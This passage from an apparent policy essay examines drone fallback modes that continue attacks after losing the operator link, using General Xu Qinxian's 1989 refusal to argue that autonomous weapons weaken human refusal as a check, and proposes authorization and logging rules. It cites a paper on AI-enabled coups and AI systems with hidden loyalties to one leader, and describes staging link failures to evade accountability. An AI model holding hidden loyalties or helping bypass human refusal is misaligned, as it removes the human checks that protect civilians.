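If Ukraine would not accept that either, limits set before launch could partly substitute for the ability to recall a drone. Restricting targets to launchers, radars and tanks makes the software less likely to pick a civilian vehicle. A perimeter keeps the drone away from places the crew has not checked, provided the drone ditches when it can no longer confirm its position.

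A time limit should run from the last moment a person saw the area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilian vehicle appears on a supply road once an hour on average. A drone arrives 10 minutes after the last reconnaissance picture and may search for 30 minutes. The chance that a civilian vehicle will appear between the picture and the end of the search is 49%. Cutting the search to 5 minutes lowers the chance to 22%. If the picture is also only 2 minutes old when the drone arrives, the chance falls to 11%. The December draft mentioned duration but not the age of the information.

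Its limit on the number of attacks has a similar weakness. A one-way drone can attack only once, so it meets any such limit, but a brigade that launches 100 of them can carry out 100 attacks. To restrain the brigade, the limit would have to cover the whole operation.

The convention already contains binding limits of this kind for mines, which also act without an operator. Under its amended mine protocol of 1996, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and each mine needs a backup that deactivates it. The United States, Russia and Ukraine have joined that protocol. Drones would be harder to inspect because a crew can change the search limit before every flight, whereas a mine's timer is part of its design.

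## Operators who refuse an order, and weapons that no longer need them

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Drone operators can refuse orders too, but refusing achieves little if the drone can complete the attack without them.

### What Xu refused to do

A six-hour recording of Xu's court-martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. The historian Wu Renhua, one of the people who posted the video, says he checked its details. Two other historians of the protests see no reason to doubt it, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen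 Square* (2025).

Xu was in hospital with a kidney stone when his superiors summoned him. *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (Human Rights in China, 2025), an English transcript, records what he told the judges about the meeting. His superiors wanted 15,000 soldiers with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles in Beijing by 20 May. When he asked what the "other weapons" on the list were, they said heavy machine guns. Xu said that the protests were a political movement that needed a political solution. He told them that the police should be enough if force was necessary, and that the army should stay in the suburbs if it had to come. He said that battle lines are clear in combat, but that in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together". He warned that whoever carried out the order badly would become "a sinner in history".

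His refusal was more limited than is often believed. Under pressure from his superiors, he passed the order by telephone to the 38th's political commissar, adding that he would not command the operation himself. He told the court that the army should obey but that he was unwilling to take part. The prosecution also claimed he had said that such an order should come from the state and not the Communist Party, but he denied saying this. A day after the meeting, an officer begged him to stay with the army if it went into Beijing. He agreed, but it was too late.

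The leadership cut off his contact with the 38th's officers and later detained him. The court sentenced him to five years in prison. He told a Hong Kong newspaper in 2011 that he had no regrets, and he died in 2021. Under a new commander, the 38th shot both bystanders and people who resisted as it advanced into Beijing on the night of 3–4 June. Soldiers killed hundreds of people that night, or thousands by some estimates.

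### What refusing achieved

Xu didn't stop the crackdown, and he probably didn't delay it much. The army's first attempt to enter the city failed mainly because residents blocked the roads. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes a convoy of 10,000 soldiers that was stuck for three days while students brought them food and argued with them. The commanders withdrew the troops because they worried the men might waver. After about ten days of political instruction outside the city, the soldiers went back in.

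The refusal led to rumours that the 38th's officers had resigned en masse. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the 39th Group Army, took extra ammunition because he feared having to fight the 38th. Seven senior commanders signed a petition asking the leadership to withdraw the troops, though there is no evidence that Xu's example prompted it. American military intelligence reported serious splits in the leadership and security forces, according to the National Security Archive (2014).

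But according to Jacobs and Buckley, Xu's refusal also increased the leaders' fear of a divided army and prompted them to mobilize between 180,000 and 250,000 soldiers. It may therefore have made the crackdown larger.

Xu Feng, who commanded Li's division, refused more quietly. When he learned of the killing on the night of 3 June, he kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended their radio had broken down. Li remembers frantic calls about where the division was. Xu's soldiers killed nobody in the centre of Beijing, but other units still reached the square.

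One person who refuses an order can keep their own unit out of an attack, and can encourage or frighten others. The refusal stops the attack only if the leadership can't find a replacement, or if so many people refuse that too few are left to carry it out.

### The argument about fallback modes

A weapon that continues without its operator could weaken this check. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

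1. While the operator link works, the operator of a remotely controlled drone can refuse to complete an attack until just before impact.
2. If the link fails and a fallback mode continues the attack, the operator loses that ability.
3. The people who configure the drone decide whether it continues.
4. A leader who expects operators to refuse therefore has a reason to prefer drones that can continue without them.

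*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues more broadly that anyone who wants to seize power or keep it illegally has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems that replace those people would remove that obstacle. The paper warns about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, including systems whose developers have hidden that loyalty. It mostly concerns AI far more capable than a drone's guidance module, so it supports the general idea more than it supports any claim about fallback modes.

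Human Rights Watch (2012) made a similar point much earlier, warning that autocrats could direct fully autonomous weapons against their own people and that such weapons could show no compassion for their victims. As International Business Times summarized the argument, authoritarian leaders could subjugate a population "without fear of revolt".

The table compares the last point at which somebody can refuse.

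| Force | Who has to cooperate | Last chance to refuse | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Officers and each soldier who shoots | Before each shot | The soldiers decide what to do |
| Drone set to fly home | Launch crew and a pilot | Just before impact | The attack ends |
| Drone with target lock | Launch crew and a pilot | While the link lasts, if the pilot can break off | The drone attacks the target the pilot chose |
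| Drone that searches an area | Launch crew | While the link lasts, if anyone is watching | The drone keeps searching |
| Ballistic missile | Launch crew | Launch | Nothing changes |

Xu Feng's trick would work with only one of the three drones in the table, the one that flies home after losing its link. A pilot who didn't want to attack could switch off the transmitter and blame jamming. The other two drones would still attack after the transmitter was switched off.

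### How free the operator is

Remote operation already makes some kinds of refusal less likely. The students in Beijing could talk to the soldiers for three days because the soldiers were sitting in trucks in front of them, but a crowd can't talk to a drone pilot in a barracks 20 km away. The pilot may see on the screen that the supposed rioters are teenagers and refuse, but a commander watching the same screen can hand the controls to somebody else.

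People can also commit violence that nobody ordered. Wang Yongli, who was with the 38th, told Jacobs and Buckley that frightened and angry soldiers started shooting into the crowd although "no one said to shoot". A machine would not have done that out of rage. Human Rights Watch accepts in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that soldiers and police sometimes violate human rights egregiously. But Bonnie Docherty argues in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people can at least uphold those rights, while machines can neither comply with them nor understand the consequences of their actions.

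Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the order. Obedient software may kill fewer people than panicking soldiers if the leadership wants restraint, but soldiers who hesitate save lives when their leaders want a massacre.

### What the crew can still refuse

Even when drones have a fallback mode, people still have to transport, arm and launch them, and any of those people can refuse. But they lose the chance to change their minds later. Someone who launches a drone to search an area has to decide before seeing any of the people it may kill. In 1989, the chance to reconsider was important. Li said that his unit had instructions not to fire the first shot and that shooting demonstrators seemed a remote possibility. His commander held the division back only after hearing what was happening elsewhere.

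Once a pilot has locked a drone onto a target, losing the link does little to reduce the pilot's chance to refuse, because the pilot has already agreed to attack and usually has less than two minutes left to reconsider. A leader who wants to kill protesters with these drones still needs a willing pilot for each attack.

Area search changes the numbers much more. Suppose nine soldiers in ten would refuse to attack a crowd. A leader who wants 100 pilots to attack at once has to ask about 1,000 people, and the 900 who refuse know about the order. If a crew of ten can launch 100 searching drones, he has to ask only about 100 people, and 90 refuse. He would start with the units he trusts most, so he would have to ask fewer people in either case. If he wasn't in a hurry, a few willing pilots could also fly one drone after another. But a small, carefully chosen crew can more easily keep a plan secret,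 and secrecy mattered to China's leaders too. According to The New York Times, Wu thinks they may have summoned generals one at a time to keep them from sharing their doubts.

An attack needs fewer people when software chooses the targets, and a leader with drones like Ukraine's mid-range ones wouldn't have to wait for a lost link to use that software. A fallback mode for lost links matters mainly because it gives an army an ordinary military reason to buy the software and put it on thousands of drones.

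### Who configures the drone

The engineers and officers who configure the weapon can also refuse. An engineer might leave out a mode that attacks people, or tell a journalist about the mode. DevDroid withheld automatic firing from its machine guns to protect Ukrainian soldiers, not because it objected to an order.

Engineers are a weaker check than soldiers because they work long before anyone gives an order to shoot. They can believe they are helping soldiers at a front where radio links are jammed. The same program may later run on drones over the capital with a different list of targets, and nobody has to ask the engineers again. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern about hidden loyalties also applies, because a crew that thinks its drones will fly home after losing contact can't refuse a setting it doesn't know about.

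### Lost links over a demonstration

Protesters rarely have jammers, so if a police drone attacked a crowd and the government blamed a lost link, investigators would have good reason to be suspicious. They would have much less reason at the front in Ukraine, where jamming is common.

But the government could cause the failure itself. It owns jammers, and governments often shut down mobile networks during protests, which would cut off any drone that relies on them. If a satellite provider withdrew its service, the government would have another excuse. A former party researcher told Jacobs and Buckley that in 1989 Deng Xiaoping and his allies disconnected many of the "red phones" that senior officials used to talk to one another. A leadership that cuts off its own officials' telephones to suppress dissent might also cut its drone operators' links.

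If the leader deliberately caused a real link failure, he could say in his defence that nobody had ordered the attack and that the drone had malfunctioned under jamming, even if he had chosen both the fallback mode and the time of the jamming.

### Whether a leader would want such drones

Xi Jinping is one example of a leader who doesn't trust his officers. Deccan Herald's *China Military Crisis* reports that he came to see any sign of disobedience in the army as a potential political threat and has removed dozens of senior officers. The report doesn't connect the purge to autonomous weapons.

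Such a leader can also use older methods. China's leadership replaced Xu and brought in troops from across the country, and that was enough. Armies also have missiles and artillery that nobody can call back after firing, but these still need crews, and they destroy whole streets. That makes them poorly suited to attacking a few hundred people in a capital the leader wants to keep governing. Searching drones are more tempting because they are more selective, but a small explosive drone can't clear a square, guard a ministry or arrest anyone. For the next few years at least, a government that loses the loyalty of most of its soldiers and police can't replace them with the drones now flying in Ukraine.

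The best objection to this conclusion is that a suspicious leader also has to fear the drones. If ten people can launch 100 searching drones at protesters, ten disloyal officers can launch them at the presidential palace, and nobody can recall them after the link fails. A leader who fears a coup would therefore want what Feaver calls assertive control, with codes and a working link that let him stop any weapon at any time. He would prefer a fallback mode only if he was confident his own people controlled the settings and the launchers, perhaps because he had given the drones to a small guard force and kept them away from the regular army.

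There appears to be no documented case of a government using a fallback mode to get around operators who refused an order or might have refused one. The known drones with such a mode belong to armies that want to hit an enemy despite jamming. A hidden case would be hard to detect, for the same reasons that nobody can prove how the Libyan drones chose their targets, but this difficulty is not evidence that one has happened. Such use remains a risk, and the risk is more serious with area search than with target lock.

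### Rules on who may enable a fallback mode

Any mode that continues an attack after the link fails would be off by default until a crew turned it on for a particular mission. Someone would then have to make a deliberate choice, which they could refuse to make and might later have to explain. The military objection is that a tired crew under fire will forget the setting, and the drone will turn back at the first burst of jamming. This is a good objection for target lock, because the Ukrainian systems hand control to the software at that point anyway. It is weaker for area search, which planners prepare in advance. Crews that use the VGI-9 already enter a PIN before each mission, so one more setting would take them only a few seconds.

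A military could require someone outside the launching unit to approve area search, perhaps by supplying a code that unlocks the mode. Officers will object that jamming may cut them off from that person too, or that the target will be gone before they get an answer. This is the same always/never dilemma that nuclear forces face. Headquarters can reduce the delay by approving an area and a period beforehand, but this approval becomes a weak check if headquarters renews it automatically every week.

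Separate authorization also does not restrain a leader who controls both offices. Xu suggested that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could discuss the order to move troops into Beijing. A country with an independent legislature could let the army use area search in a declared war zone but require a vote before its use elsewhere in the country. Generals will object that an invader may reach a new region before parliament meets. The law could meet most of that objection by allowing emergency use for a short period, perhaps two days, after which permission lapses unless parliament confirms it. A leader could still use the weapons in the capital during that period.

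Police should not be allowed to use weapons that keep attacking after losing their operator link. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* points out that armies' autonomous weapons could easily be adapted for policing, where human rights law is generally stricter than the law of armed conflict. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and a drone that has lost its link can't negotiate or give someone time to surrender. Human Rights Watch also argues that the mere threat of such weapons could frighten people away from peaceful protests. It wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to cover law enforcement as well as war, whereas the talks in Geneva have concentrated on armed conflict.

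The military objection is that the line between policing and war is unclear. An army may have to fight insurgents in its own cities, and police may need interceptors that can bring down an explosive drone despite jamming. An exception for interceptors that attack only uncrewed aircraft would solve the second problem without weakening the ban much. The first is harder, because if the ban covered only the police, a government could get around it by sending the army, as China did when it declared martial law. The ban should therefore cover tasks such as controlling a crowd, whether police or soldiers carry them out. Even then, a government could call the crowd an armed rebellion, and a court might not rule on that until after the attack.

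To help establish why a link failed, a drone and its operator station could log signal strength, interference and any command to disconnect. An independent body could then compare these logs with measurements from nearby receivers. If the station's transmitter went silent while every other radio in the district worked normally, jamming would be an unlikely explanation. If someone did jam the area, several receivers could help locate the jamming transmitter, perhaps on the roof of a government building. The body would need its own receivers, because a government that stages a link failure can also falsify its logs.

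Armies will object that an enemy would learn from such records which jammers work against their drones and at what distance. That justifies keeping records from the front secret for some months, as with video of attacks. It gives a government much less reason to withhold records from investigators after a drone attacks a demonstration in its own capital.
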